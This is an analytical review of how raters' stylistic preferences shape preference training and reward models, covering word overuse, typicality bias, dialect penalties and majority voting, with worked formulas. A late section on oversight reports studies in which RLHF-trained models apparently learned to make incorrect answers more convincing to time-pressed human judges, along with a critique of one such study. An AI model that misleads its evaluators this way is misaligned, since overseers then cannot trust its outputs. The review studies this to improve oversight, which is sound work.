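Some research on essay marking compares markers who learned to write in different traditions. *Cultural Experience as Rater-Text Interaction* (Wang, 2010) describes two studies by Kobayashi and Rinnert that come close to testing whether raters prefer their own style. In the 1996 study, Japanese students with no training in English composition gave higher marks to English essays organised in a typically Japanese way, while teachers who were native English speakers gave higher marks to essays organised in the American way. The 2001 study used 16 essays altered to have features of either the English or the Japanese tradition. An essay in the English tradition might state a thesis and argue for it, while one in the Japanese tradition might take no strong position and leave more to the reader. Less experienced Japanese readers preferred the Japanese features, and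 more experienced ones leaned toward the English features.

Here the same kind of essay did better with one group and worse with another, which a shared taste cannot explain. But the groups differed both in how they wrote and in what they had learned to regard as good writing, and the change with experience suggests that this learning mattered. Nobody appears to have compared individual readers' own essays with the marks they gave. Wang also describes Hamp-Lyons's finding that native English speakers with experience of another language were more tolerant of its patterns in students' English. Those teachers presumably didn't write that way themselves, so familiarity from reading may be enough to make a reader more tolerant.

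Other comparisons of language background gave mixed results. Wang had 27 English teachers mark essays after training, and the Chinese teachers' scores differed significantly from those of the Americans, including Americans who had taught in China. Johnson and Lim studied 17 raters, most of them experienced and certified, for an established English exam and found no bias connected with first language. Only four were non-native speakers, so the study could easily have missed such a bias.

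Raters can also give similar scores for different reasons. Shi compared 46 teachers of English, some native speakers and some not, who judged the same ten essays. The two groups' scores did not differ significantly, but the native speakers made more positive comments on content and language, and the non-native speakers made more negative comments on organisation and length. A rater could therefore favour familiar sentences and still give the same total as a colleague if she marked the essay down for something else.

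Training can reduce these differences. Shohamy, Gordon and Kraemer compared professional English teachers with native speakers in other jobs, some of whom had received training in marking. Training significantly affected their scores, but profession did not. *Rater characteristics, response content, and scoring contexts* (2022) provides the most extensive evidence, covering 1,329 raters in an American school testing programme. To qualify, raters had to match expert scores at least 70% of the time on one of two ten-response tests. The programme then mixed responses that experts had already scored into their work. Across 644,670 of these checks, the raters' scores differed from the experts' by an average of only 0.15 points on a scale from 0 to 2.

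Differences between raters explained little of the variation in accuracy. Performance on the qualifying tests predicted who would be accurate, but experience and education did not. Each rater's accuracy also varied from one response to the next and from day to day, and people show the same kind of inconsistency when they judge chatbots.

The same training would probably not make raters of assistant responses agree as closely. The students wrote short answers to set tasks, and a three-point scale leaves little room for taste. The programme could also correct its raters because experts had already scored each response. When two kettle responses give the same advice equally well, no expert can say which is better. If a company trained its raters to prefer the short one, the terse rater and her colleague would agree without either becoming a better judge.

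## What a whole rater pool shares, and how training enlarges it

Comparing raters with one another cannot reveal a habit they all share, because their agreement would look like evidence of quality. Researchers need a comparison from outside the pool, such as text a model wrote before it was trained on anyone's votes.

### Words that raters may have promoted

Tom Juzek and Zina Ward made such a comparison in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*. Readers had noticed that chatbots overuse certain words, such as "delve" and "intricate", and Juzek and Ward wanted to know whether human feedback was the cause. They used the Base version of Meta's small model Llama 3.2, from before post-training, and the Instruct version, from after it. They gave each version the first half of 9,853 medical abstracts from 2020 to continue, then compared how often each word appeared in the two sets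 of continuations, which ran to more than two million words each.

The verb "underscore" appeared 4.3 times per million words in Base's text and 124.9 times in Instruct's. "Nuanced" went from 0.6 to 51.4. Instruct used 814 words significantly more often than Base did, and 813 of them were also more frequent in Instruct's text than in the human-written second halves of the abstracts. A few words on the list are probably there by chance, such as "radar", which was the subject of several abstracts.

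The comparison shows what post-training as a whole promoted. Juzek and Ward consider human preferences the most likely cause, because nobody has shown that the other steps, such as teaching the model to follow instructions, lead to overused words. But a model could pick up vocabulary from the example answers it is trained to imitate, even if raters didn't prefer those words.

Juzek and Ward therefore tested whether people prefer text that contains these words. They scored each word by dividing its percentage growth between the two versions by 1,000, so "underscore" scores about 2.8 and "of", which grew by 2%, scores almost zero. A text's score is the sum of its words' scores. Llama Instruct wrote 500 abstracts from each of 50 sets of keywords, and they discarded any that contained notorious words such as "delve" or "realm", which readers might recognise as signs of AI. From the rest, they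 chose 30 pairs of abstracts. Each pair had the same subject and nearly the same length but very different scores, which averaged 7.2 for the higher-scoring abstracts and 1.7 for the lower-scoring ones.

AI companies often hire raters in the Global South, so the researchers recruited 400 people from countries in that region where English is an official or widely used language. Participants were 30 years old on average, with 90% from Africa and 10% from Southeast Asia. Nearly half of the recruits failed the quality checks, mostly by missing instructions hidden in the text. The rest gave 4,039 usable ratings and chose the version with more of the promoted words 52.4% of the time.

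The main test found this difference significant (*p* < 0.01), but it treated every rating as independent, although each person supplied about 19. A second analysis allowed for differences between people and between pairs, but it tested whether the rate differed from zero rather than from 50%, the rate expected by chance. Its published figures put 52.4% only about 1.5 standard errors above 50%. Chance would produce a gap that large about one time in eight, so the preference is less certain than the main test suggests.

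It also didn't grow steadily with the number of promoted words. The score differences were largest in pairs where one version contained "nuanced", and people chose that version only 46.6% of the time. In the other pairs, they chose the higher-scoring version 54.5% of the time. Juzek and Ward noticed this only after seeing the results. They suspect that "nuanced" stood out to readers, as "delve" seems to have done in their earlier experiment.

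Juzek and Ward (2024) describe that experiment in *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*. They had identified 21 words that ChatGPT-3.5 overused and that had spread rapidly in medical abstracts since 2020. They had ChatGPT rewrite abstracts in two versions, one with at least three of these words and one with none, and recruited 201 people in India to rate them. Across 607 usable ratings, people slightly preferred the versions without the words, but the difference was not significant.

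Half of the 30 pairs had a version with "delve" in its first sentence, and people chose the other version about 58% of the time. In the remaining pairs, they chose the version with the overused words about 52% of the time. That is close to the later result, but with so few ratings it could easily be due to chance. The method may also have made people less likely to choose the versions with these words, because ChatGPT had to include them whether or not they suited the subject. An abstract that must use "surpasses" when it has no comparison to make will be worse as a result. The later experiment avoided this problem by using texts in which the words had appeared without being requested.

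### "Delve" and the raters' own English

In 2024 Alex Hern suggested in *The Guardian* that ChatGPT's frequent use of "delve" came from the English of African workers who helped train it. He wrote that business writers in Nigeria use the word much more than those in England or the United States, and that the model now "writes slightly like an African". If he is right, "delve" could be an example of a whole rater pool favouring its own style.

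However, Hern describes workers who supplied examples of input and output. A model that imitates those examples would learn "delve" even if no rater preferred it. To show that raters prefer their own style, one would need evidence that they used the word more than other people do and also favored responses containing it.

The evidence that Nigerians use it more is weak. Ugwuanyi (2026), in *AI systems and the reproduction of (standard) language ideologies in World Englishes*, searched a large collection of online news. "Delve into" appeared about 1.5 to 1.7 times per million words from 2018 to 2022 and 4.7 times in 2023, after ChatGPT's release. The phrase was most common in several Asian varieties of English, including those of Malaysia, Hong Kong and India, and neither Nigeria nor Ghana was near the top. But usage in news may differ from usage in business correspondence, and the collection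 includes recent articles that chatbots may have helped to write.

Juzek and Ward also checked a collection of English from around the world and found no variety in which the overused words were especially common. This test could easily have missed a difference, because the collection had only about a million words for most varieties. "Delve" appears once or twice per million words in Wikipedia and ordinary news text, so a sample that size would contain one or two examples.

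Some writers did recognise the vocabulary as their own. When the investor Paul Graham called "delve" a sign that ChatGPT had written an email, people from Nigeria and elsewhere replied that they had learned such words at school and used them in formal writing long before chatbots. Their replies make the hypothesis more plausible for the formal English taught in many former colonies than for Nigerian English in particular. Hern called it "the final indignity" that African English now sounds like AI, and Ugwuanyi objects that this treats sounding African as undesirable.

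The Indian participants marked down abstracts that opened with "delve", even though "delve into" is relatively common in Indian news. This appears to count against the hypothesis, but the word was notorious by then, and they may have been rejecting text that seemed to come from a chatbot.

Neither experiment collected samples of the participants' writing or asked whether they used the words themselves, so neither can show that people voted for their own vocabulary. *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* leaves the cause open but suggests other explanations. Raters tend to be young, and almost all the overused words were already becoming more common before chatbots, so raters may share their generation's taste. Alternatively, hurried raters may skim unfamiliar text and treat certain words as a sign of quality, whether or not they would write those words. A short writing task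 before the votes would have helped to separate these explanations.

### A preference for typical text

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, propose a broader shared taste. They argue that people favour familiar text, partly because it is easier to process, and that this makes trained models repetitive. They call the tendency typicality bias, and measure how typical a response is by its probability under a base model, π_ref, which has learned to predict text but has not yet had any preference training. The reward that raters' votes imply is then

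$$r(x,y) = r_{\text{true}}(x,y) + \alpha \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) + \epsilon(x)$$

where *r*_true is how well response *y* actually serves the user and ε is noise that depends only on the prompt *x*. If α is above zero, raters favour the more typical of two equally useful responses.

To estimate α, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, an earlier NVIDIA dataset in which raters scored responses separately for correctness and helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs of responses with equal correctness scores and tested whether raters scored the response that was more probable under a base model as more helpful. They estimated α at 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 with GLM 4.5, each with a standard error of about 0.07. When one response was more typical than the other by one standard deviation, its odds of being judged more helpful were 42% to 47% higher.

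They then examined 2,500 pairs from each of four other datasets with five smaller base models. The models assigned a higher probability to the preferred response in 51.6% to 61.7% of pairs, depending on the dataset and the model. This comparison did not control for correctness, and the preferences in one dataset came from GPT-4 rather than from people.

One correct answer can still be clearer or more complete than another, and the better one may also be more predictable, as it often was in the pairs of stories that Nik Khah and Bahreini read. They also cite a finding that quality falls at both extremes of probability, so a simple preference for more probable text can't be the full explanation.

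Length could also explain part of the apparent preference for typical text. Zhang and colleagues used the average log-probability per token, which tends to be higher for longer responses. Raters often like longer responses, and the regression for the 6,874 pairs had no term for length.

People don't always prefer model-written prose, though one might expect them to if they generally preferred predictable text. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* reports that people preferred human-written product descriptions, choosing GPT-4's only 36% of the time and GPT-3.5's 29%. Language models chose GPT-4's 77% to 95% of the time. The students who compared answers from online forums leaned toward the model's, so the result probably depends on the kind of text and on how good the human version is.

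Typical text also need not resemble a rater's own writing. A base model learns what is typical from the writing of millions of people, and the terse rater's emails and her chatty colleague's may both be unlike that average. If the long kettle answer is more predictable to the base model, typicality bias would push both raters toward it, but a preference for their own style would push the terse rater toward the short answer and her colleague toward the long one.

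The two preferences are hard to distinguish only when raters write much as the base model predicts. They would conflict in a pool of raters with an unusual style. If typicality bias were a preference for one's own style, α should be smaller, or even negative, for raters whose prose is improbable under the base model. Testing this with HelpSteer would require samples of its raters' ordinary writing.

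### How a small preference grows

A preference of 52.4% can change a model's writing substantially, because training does not simply reproduce the raters' percentages. It looks for responses with a high reward, and only the penalty for drifting from the original model holds it back. The formula for reward given earlier, from Rafailov and colleagues, can be turned around to show where training ends up if it runs to completion:

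$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Here π* is the trained model, π_ref is the model just before preference training, and β is the strength of the drift penalty. In the voting formula, β is instead the weight of resemblance.

Now take two versions of a response, *A* and *B*, that differ only in style, and suppose raters choose *A* with probability *p*. Under the Bradley–Terry model, *A*'s lead in reward is the log-odds of that vote, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)). Substituting it gives

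$$\frac{\pi^*(A)}{\pi^*(B)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B)} \times \left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

For a 52.4% preference, *p*/(1 − *p*) is 1.10. At β = 0.1 the exponent is 10, so training multiplies the odds of style *A* by about 2.6. A model that used the style half the time before training would use it 72% of the time afterwards. The table shows how the result changes with β.

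| β | Growth in the odds of the style | Share if it started at 50% | Share if it started at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 times | 52% | 11% |
| 0.5 | 1.2 times | 55% | 12% |
| 0.1 | 2.6 times | 72% | 22% |
| 0.05 | 6.8 times | 87% | 43% |

The calculation assumes that the reward model learns the preference exactly, that its scores stay on the log-odds scale, that training reaches the optimum and that the two versions are equally good. Developers can rescale rewards or stop training early, so the same β may produce more growth in one pipeline than in another.

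Training enlarges preferences for substance in the same way. If raters chose a clearer answer 60% of the time, training at β = 0.1 would multiply the model's odds of producing it by about 58. Style therefore matters most when responses are nearly equal in other respects. If the favoured style made answers slightly worse, and raters therefore chose them only 49% of the time, training would make that style rarer.

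Training can also enlarge a preference for one's own style in this way if one style is more common among the raters. Suppose 70% of raters write tersely and 30% write at length, and each rater chooses their own style 60% of the time when quality is equal. The short version then wins 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 40% = 54% of the votes, and at β = 0.1 its odds grow about fivefold. If the two groups were the same size, the votes would split evenly and neither style would grow, even though each rater would still prefer their own style just as strongly.

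Zhang and colleagues apply the formula to typicality bias. Adding α log π_ref to the reward gives

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}\; e^{\,r_{\text{true}}(x,y)/\beta}$$

An exponent above 1 makes common responses more common and rare ones rarer. If a model would produce one joke four times as often as another equally good joke, an exponent of 2 raises that ratio to 16, and a large enough exponent gives nearly everyone the same joke.

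The estimate α = 0.57 comes from the average log-probability per token, but the formula uses the log-probability of the whole response, so α must first be divided by the number of tokens. For a 100-token response, this gives α = 0.0057 and, with β = 0.1, an exponent of about 1.06. For a 20-token joke the exponent is about 1.3. Without the correction it would be 6.7. Typicality bias of the measured size would therefore make long answers only slightly more uniform at this β, and it is probably not the main reason that trained models repeat themselves. Zhang and colleagues discuss other possible causes, including fine-tuning on example answers and optimisation methods that favour majority tastes.

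### Has anyone measured this growth?

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, studied how reward models learn from preference pairs. They used GPT-4o to write pairs of responses that differed mainly in one feature: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery or vagueness. People in the United States and Britain judged most of the pairs, and four reward models scored them. Averaged over the five features, the correlation between having more of a feature and being preferred was +0.36 for the reward models and −0.12 for people.

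The training data partly explain this. In a sample of 2,500 pairs from the dataset used to train all four reward models, the response with jargon was preferred 54.4% of the time when the other had none. That preference is slight, but on the new pairs the reward models disagreed with the human majority about jargon more than half the time.

However, a reward model can appear to exaggerate a preference even if it learns it perfectly. Suppose it learns that raters prefer responses with jargon 54.4% of the time. Its scores have no randomness, so when two responses are otherwise equal, it will always score the one with jargon slightly higher, and a count of its choices will show a 100% preference. Bharadwaj and colleagues mostly counted choices, so their results don't show how large the gaps in reward were. But counting choices can't explain why the average correlations had opposite signs. The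 reward models had learned to favour features that the new judges slightly disliked, perhaps because those features often came with better answers in the training data.

The changes in Llama's vocabulary provide a rough check on the later stages. "Underscore" became 29 times as common between Base and Instruct. At β = 0.1, the formula predicts only a 2.6-fold increase, even if the whole 52.4% preference was for that one word. To reach 29, β would have to be about 0.03, or raters would have to choose text with the word about 58% of the time. The formula predicts the wrong direction for "nuanced", which became much more common although participants tended to reject texts containing it. Llama's raters may have liked these words more than the participants did, since the experiment took place after the words had become familiar as signs of AI. Imitating example answers could also have made the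 words more common.

The formula overpredicts the growth of list formatting. In the training sample, when only one response in a pair had a list, it was preferred 65.5% of the time. At β = 0.1, the formula predicts that this preference would multiply the odds of a list by about 600, so chatbots would use one in almost every answer. The formula assumes equal quality, but the responses with lists may also have been more complete. It is therefore more useful for showing how a small preference can grow than for predicting how much a particular habit will grow.

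Other measurements show model output becoming more uniform after training, as the formula for typicality predicts. The stories that Nik Khah and Bahreini studied became more predictable after post-training. When Zhang and colleagues asked a model to name a US state, it said California 95% of the time. Its answers varied much more when they asked for several states with a probability for each. But raters probably had little preference for California over Ohio, so this kind of repetition may have little to do with their taste in prose.

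Reward models also have biases that probably don't come from raters. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) had ten reward models score every token in their vocabularies as an answer to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Eight of the ten gave significantly higher scores to words that are more frequent in English, partly because positive words also tend to be common. After the researchers controlled for that, the effect remained significant in five models, and in eight when the question asked for the worst thing ever.

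This looks like typicality bias, but Christian and colleagues suspect that it comes from the base model each reward model was built on. Developers usually make a reward model by training an existing language model further on preference pairs, so traces of the original can survive. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) supports this. It compares reward models built on Llama, which initially favoured words about agency, with ones built on Gemma, which favoured words about communion, meaning connection with others. More preference data brought the two closer together, but one design still showed a striking gap after more than 630,000 preferences. A chatbot's stylistic habit therefore doesn't prove that its raters shared it.

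### Dialects

A rater pool may also share a dialect. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested how 17 reward models treat African American Language (AAL). They used a program to translate 1,843 prompts, each with a better and a worse response, from mainstream American English into AAL. For example, "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?" became "What my partner iPhone PIN?"

On average, the reward models picked the better response 4 percentage points less often when the text was in AAL, and the drop was significant for 12 of the 17. All 17 also scored the AAL versions of responses lower, by 0.44 to 1.03 standard deviations. They scored mainstream responses higher than AAL responses even when the prompt was in AAL. Training a chatbot with these reward models would discourage it from matching an AAL speaker's style.

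One possible explanation is that most of the raters behind the training data did not write in AAL and favoured their own dialect. Mire and colleagues found little AAL in the preference datasets, so the reward models may also have been trained on too little of it to score it accurately. Raters may also have shared the common prejudice that AAL is incorrect or offensive, which people can hold however they write themselves. The datasets contain too little information about the raters to tell these explanations apart.

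Awkward translation may account for some of the penalty. AAL speakers judged that one of the two translation methods preserved meaning well, but they rated its output only 3 out of 5 for naturalness. Mire and colleagues also tested 2,365 pairs in which people had written both versions, mostly tweets in AAL and their mainstream equivalents. Nine reward models scored the AAL versions higher, six scored the mainstream versions higher and two showed no significant difference. This result supports the translation explanation, although the texts had no prompts and were unlike assistant responses.

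*The Dialect Tax* (Yang, 2026) found no consistent penalty for questions in AAL across ten newer reward models. Yang kept a correct answer the same and changed only the dialect of the question. Scores were slightly higher with standard English on algorithm problems and slightly higher with AAL on logic and planning problems. This shows how a user's dialect affects reward scores, but not whether responses written in that dialect score higher.

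Yang's other measurements allow a test of typicality bias. Across nine base models, the average log-probability per token was about 0.56 lower for AAL text than for the same text in standard English. With α at 0.57, the standard version's reward would be 0.32 higher, which would give it about 58% of votes between equally good responses. The machine-translated responses fit this prediction, but the tweets don't. The prediction is only approximate because the two studies used different base models.

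Mire and colleagues cite a study in which AAL speakers rated a chatbot that used AAL as less trustworthy and less suited to its role than one that used standard English. This is the opposite of what we would expect if people preferred responses in their own dialect. The imitation may have been poor, or it may have seemed presumptuous coming from a machine. Many people also use one dialect with friends and a more formal one for official business, and they may expect an assistant to use the formal one.

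## What the preference does to oversight, and what can be done

A rater's preference for her own style does the most harm when she is checking whether an answer is correct. Suppose one answer to the kettle question recommends citric acid, which dissolves limescale, and another recommends bleach, which doesn't. Under the Bradley–Terry model, if she favors the correct answer by 1 in log-odds, she chooses it σ(1) = 73.1% of the time.

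Now suppose that one of the answers also resembles her own writing, and that the resemblance adds 0.5 in that answer's favor. She then chooses correctly σ(1.5) = 81.8% of the time if the correct answer resembles her writing, and σ(0.5) = 62.2% of the time if the bleach answer does. If right and wrong answers resemble it equally often, the gains and losses nearly cancel and her accuracy is 72.0%. If the wrong answer always resembles her writing, she makes about 38 mistakes in every 100 votes, up from 27 without the preference.

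A lead of 1 may overstate how strongly human raters favor the better response. *Dissecting Human and LLM Preferences* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) used about 5,200 comparisons from Chatbot Arena (now Arena) to estimate how 29 properties of a response affected its chance of winning. All else being equal, people preferred the response with fewer severe errors 62.9% of the time, a lead of only 0.53. A style preference of 0.5 would almost cancel that lead. Having fewer moderate errors raised a response's chance of winning to only 52.5%.

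### Personal and shared preferences

A company can ask several raters to compare the same pair of answers and accept the majority's choice. The table gives the chance that the majority is right when the correct answer leads by only 0.3 and raters vote independently. In the "personal" column, each rater's own style is equally likely to match either answer, and the rater favors the matching answer by 0.5. In the "shared" column, every rater favors the wrong answer's style by 0.5.

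| Number of raters | No style preference | Personal preferences | Shared preference for the wrong answer's style |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57% | 57% | 45% |
| 9 | 68% | 67% | 38% |
| 101 | 93% | 92% | 16% |

Personal preferences barely reduce the accuracy of a majority vote here, because raters with different styles favor different responses. With the shared preference, a single vote is right slightly less than half the time, so adding raters makes a wrong majority more likely.

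When the correct answer leads by 1, a shared preference of 0.5 doesn't outweigh it. A majority of nine raters chooses correctly 78% of the time, compared with 93% if they have no style preference, and a majority of 101 raters almost always chooses correctly. But the correct answer's share of the votes still settles at 62% instead of 73%. A reward model trained on those votes would learn a lead half as large as it should be.

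A model that copies its users' style can give personal preferences the same effect as a shared one. Visitors to an arena mostly vote on answers to their own prompts. *compar:IA* (Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues, 2026) reports that people on the French arena used the site's suggested prompts for less than 6% of queries. Suppose model B copies its user's style better than model A does. A terse rater gets B's mistakes in short sentences, and a chatty one gets them in long, friendly sentences. Their tastes are opposite, but both lean toward B. Recruiting voters with other styles wouldn't help, since B would match them too.

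If matching voters' own writing adds 0.5 to the log-odds that each voter prefers B, B's lead on a leaderboard grows by 0.5 however many people vote. Arenas often report scores on the Elo scale, where a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one. The match would therefore give B about 87 more points without any improvement in its answers.

### Whether models copy their users

*Accommodation Goes Both Ways* measures copying in real ChatGPT conversations. Take one kind of word, such as negations. Let *a* be 1 if a message contains a negation and 0 if it doesn't, and let *b* be the same for the reply. The convergence score is

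$$\text{Conv} = P(b = 1 \mid a = 1) - P(b = 1)$$

In English, ChatGPT's replies contained a negation 21 percentage points more often after a message with a negation than they did overall, a score of 0.213. Users replying to ChatGPT scored 0.081. Averaged over nine kinds of function words, ChatGPT scored 0.068 and its users 0.035, while people talking with one another scored between 0.020 and 0.036. ChatGPT also adapted more than its users in the seven other languages tested. Its score did not rise consistently during conversations, so a rater who reads only one reply could still encounter the effect.

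Some of this may come from length, because a long message is more likely to contain a negation and may also get a long reply. ChatGPT scored 0.442 for common nouns, but an answer about a kettle will almost always use the word "kettle". The conversations also date from the time of GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4, and newer models may behave differently.

Blevins and colleagues had 16 Gemma and Llama models take over one speaker's part in everyday dialogues, film scripts and radio interviews. The models' function words matched the previous speaker's more closely than randomly chosen lines did in 44 of 48 tests. In 62.5% of the tests, the models also matched the length of the previous turn significantly better than the human speaker had, so a short question would tend to get a short answer. This may not hold for assistants, because the models were told to continue a conversation between two people,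 whereas an assistant may write 300 words in reply to a six-word question.

Durandard and colleagues found that models' answers were further in style from the question than people's answers were. This is compatible with convergence, which measures how far a writer moves toward someone rather than how far apart their styles end up. Suppose articles make up 5% of the terse rater's words and normally 10% of a model's. When answering her, the model cuts its rate to 8.5%. A human friend who normally uses 6% doesn't adapt. The model has moved 1.5 percentage points toward her but is still 3.5 points away, while the friend is one point away.

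Models seem to start with a style far from that of people. *Do LLMs write like humans?* (2025) found that the stylistic differences persist in larger models and are greater after instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests. Blevins and colleagues also found that instruction-tuned models converge less, so an assistant may begin further from its user's style than a base model does and move less toward it.

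Raters vote by comparing two responses, so if both models imitate the rater's writing to the same degree, neither gains much. The models also copy her prompt, which may not be typical of her writing. *Mind the Gap* (2025) compared messages that people sent to other people with messages they sent to a chatbot. Those sent to people scored 14.5% higher for politeness and 5.3% higher for grammar. A model that copies a hurried, ungrammatical prompt may not sound to the rater like her own writing. In the experiments described earlier, chatbots that tried to match their users were not clearly more popular, so copying may win few votes.

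### Whether familiar prose hides errors

A preference for one's own style could also make raters worse at noticing mistakes. People who proofread their own essay 20 minutes after writing it catch fewer errors than in an unfamiliar essay by someone else.

But people catch more errors in another person's essay if they have read a correct copy beforehand. Results from proofreaders who waited two weeks before checking their own essays suggest that errors in one's own essay are hard to find because the text is extremely familiar, and that having written it has no special effect.

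Rereading experiments also show that people can read faster without missing more errors. In *Fluent Rereading*, Levy, Di Persio and Hollingshead had people read the same texts four or five times and cross out misspellings, which changed each time. People got faster and caught at least as many misspellings as before. In *Proofreading familiar text*, people found errors faster and more accurately in texts they knew. *Processing changes across reading encounters* extended the result to wrong words that break the grammar or sense of a sentence. Reading also sped up when the typeface changed between readings, so people were not just getting used to the look of the page.

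These experiments count against the idea that easy reading always makes people careless. But they concern familiarity with a particular text, and a rater is familiar only with a style. Someone who has already read "student life" will notice if it becomes "student like". The terse rater can't use her years of writing short emails to work out whether the next word should be "bleach" or "citric acid".

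Unlike a misspelling, a false claim doesn't necessarily make an answer harder to read. If a rater who writes tersely finds a terse chemistry answer easier to read, she might use the time she saves to check the chemistry. She might also take the ease as a sign that the answer is true, as people seem to do with repeated statements.

Making the text harder to read may not help. The Learning Scientists' *When Revising, Read Out Loud* (2022) describes an experiment in which people caught more errors when reading aloud than when reading silently or in an awkward font. Reading aloud is an easy way to find slips in wording, but the bleach answer would sound just as fluent aloud.

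A direct test would ask people with different writing styles to find the same factual error in a terse and an expansive version of an answer. It would also need correct answers in both styles. Without them, a rater who accepts everything in her own style would look the same as one who finds it harder to tell correct answers from incorrect ones in that style.

### Mistakes in well-written answers

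There is better evidence that style in general affects whether people notice factual errors. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, gave models hidden instructions to write confidently or cautiously, and in simple or complex language. One group of online workers rated the quality of the outputs, and another marked specific kinds of error. The researchers then checked 300 examples for each kind of error themselves.

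The workers missed many factual errors, and they missed more in assertive answers. They marked more factual errors than usual in cautious answers, although Hosking and colleagues found fewer. The researchers also found fewer in complex answers, but complex language made no significant difference to how many the workers reported. The researchers acknowledge that their own marks were not strictly unbiased, but a few wrong marks would be unlikely to explain the contrast between tones.

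This preference is shared, since the workers as a group trusted assertive answers more. Hosking and colleagues didn't collect the workers' own writing, so it is unclear whether people who write assertively are more easily misled by assertive answers or recognise the tone and discount it.

In *Style Over Substance* (2023), when online workers judged accuracy, short correct answers got an Elo score of 963 and short answers with several major factual errors got 955. With an eight-point gap, the correct answer would win only about 51% of the time. Experts were much better at spotting factual errors, though not perfect. Both groups had trouble noticing spelling and grammar errors, so raters can miss even mistakes that disrupt reading if they aren't looking for them.

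*Plausibility as Failure* (2025) describes how evaluators miss such mistakes. When an answer was fluent and well organised, they tended to fill in its gaps and treat speculation as reasonable elaboration. Once the answer seemed useful overall, they were less likely to check its facts, dates and causal claims. These observations don't show how much of the effect was due to style. If a familiar style makes an answer seem more fluent, it could make evaluators more likely to miss mistakes.

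Training might make human oversight less reliable by teaching a model to produce convincing mistakes. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave people three to ten minutes to judge whether outputs were correct. After RLHF, the rate at which people accepted incorrect outputs rose by 24.1% on questions about long stories and 18.3% on programming tasks, though the models had not become better at the tasks.

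The story experiment had serious flaws, however. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts) that the reward model never received the story, so it had no way to assess which answer was right. The language model received a shortened story, which in about 86% to 88% of cases lacked the information needed to answer the question. When they fixed these problems and used a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. They didn't repeat the part of the experiment with people, and they still think that optimising for human approval can create an incentive to mislead.

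The flawed version is still informative about oversight in which the rater can't check the answer. A reward model given just the question and an argument can only reward how convincing the argument sounds. A human rater who knows nothing about descaling and has no time to look it up is in much the same position. If her approval depends partly on style, training can link that style with wrong answers even if no such link existed before.

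### Changing who votes and on what

Most proposed remedies reduce one kind of preference and leave the other. They can also remove preferences that developers have good reason to keep.

| Remedy | Effect on personal preferences | Effect on shared preferences | Legitimate preference it may discard |
|---|---|---|---|
| A varied pool of raters | They average out | Removes those that only one group holds | A style that most users really want |
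| Pairs from other people's prompts | Removes the part due to copying | Little or none | What the person asking needed |
| Both responses in one style | Removes them | Removes them | Clarity, tone and layout |
| Style terms in the regression | Needs samples of each rater's prose | Removes the measured part | Useful length or formatting |
| Separate scores for correctness | Partial | Partial | None, if an overall vote remains |
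| AI judges | Removes those of human raters | Puts the judge's own in their place | Differences between users |

Varying the pool of raters can offset the preference. In the earlier example, 70% of raters wrote tersely, and the short answer won 54% of the votes against an equally good longer one. Recruiting equal numbers of terse and expansive writers would bring its share down to 50%. A company could instead keep the raters it has and give the expansive minority's votes more weight. With a 70–30 split, weighting the two groups equally would lose a modest amount of information, since 1,000 weighted votes would be about as informative as 840 unweighted ones.

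But the company would first have to collect writing samples from its raters, because a pool that varies in age and nationality may still write in one style. Letting anyone vote doesn't guarantee variety either. Termignon and colleagues warn that voters on the French arena choose to take part. The team also expected more than 1.5 million students to use the site in 2026 through a national digital-skills programme. Balancing the groups could also discard a preference that most users hold. If 70% of users want short answers, a 54% win for the short one may fairly represent them.

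Asking people to judge responses to someone else's prompt keeps the model from copying the rater's own style. The terse rater would see answers shaped by a stranger's prompt, which would resemble her writing only by chance. This is easy to arrange, and professional raters often work this way already. However, the rater has to guess why the stranger asked, and she might reward a thorough explanation of limescale when the stranger only wanted to know whether the water was safe to drink.

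The benefit may also be small. In the study by Broukhim and colleagues, people who had written the prompts scored the responses no higher than strangers did, although the comparison was rough. A developer could measure the effect by having the prompt's writer and a stranger vote on the same pair of responses. If the writer favours the response that copies the prompt more closely and the stranger doesn't, copying probably helps a response win votes.

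A third option is to keep the writer as the judge but have a program restate the prompt in neutral wording before the models see it. The models then couldn't copy her style, but they would also lose clues that help them answer well, such as spelling that suggests the writer is a child who needs a simpler explanation.

### Rewriting both responses

If both responses have the same style, neither can gain from resembling the rater. In the formula given earlier, the part of the resemblance effect shared by all raters and the part specific to each rater both become zero. In practice, a rewrite may keep some of the original style, which could be one reason the AI judges in *Beyond the Surface* still somewhat favoured their own answers.

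It is hard to change only the style of an answer. *Style Outweighs Substance* (2024), a study of AI judges, includes prompts that tell a model to rewrite an answer in a new style, keep its core meaning and leave any factual errors uncorrected. Without the last instruction, the model might replace "bleach" with "citric acid" and hide the mistake that the rater is supposed to find. But the prompt for a concise version also tells the model to remove "helpful tips and commentary". In the kettle example, that could delete the advice to unplug the kettle first, which might be the best reason to prefer one answer.

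Rewriting can also hide signs that an answer is unreliable. A rambling answer that contradicts itself may come from a model that has misunderstood the question, and tidying the prose would make it look as reliable as a good one. Rewriting each pair takes two extra model calls, and someone has to check at least a sample of the results. The method is best suited to judging facts. If a developer also wants to know which tone or layout people like, raters can vote on the original versions as well.

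### Adjusting the votes afterwards

Public leaderboards can leave the responses alone and correct for style in the analysis. If *z* lists a response's measurable features, such as its length and number of headings, the voting formula becomes

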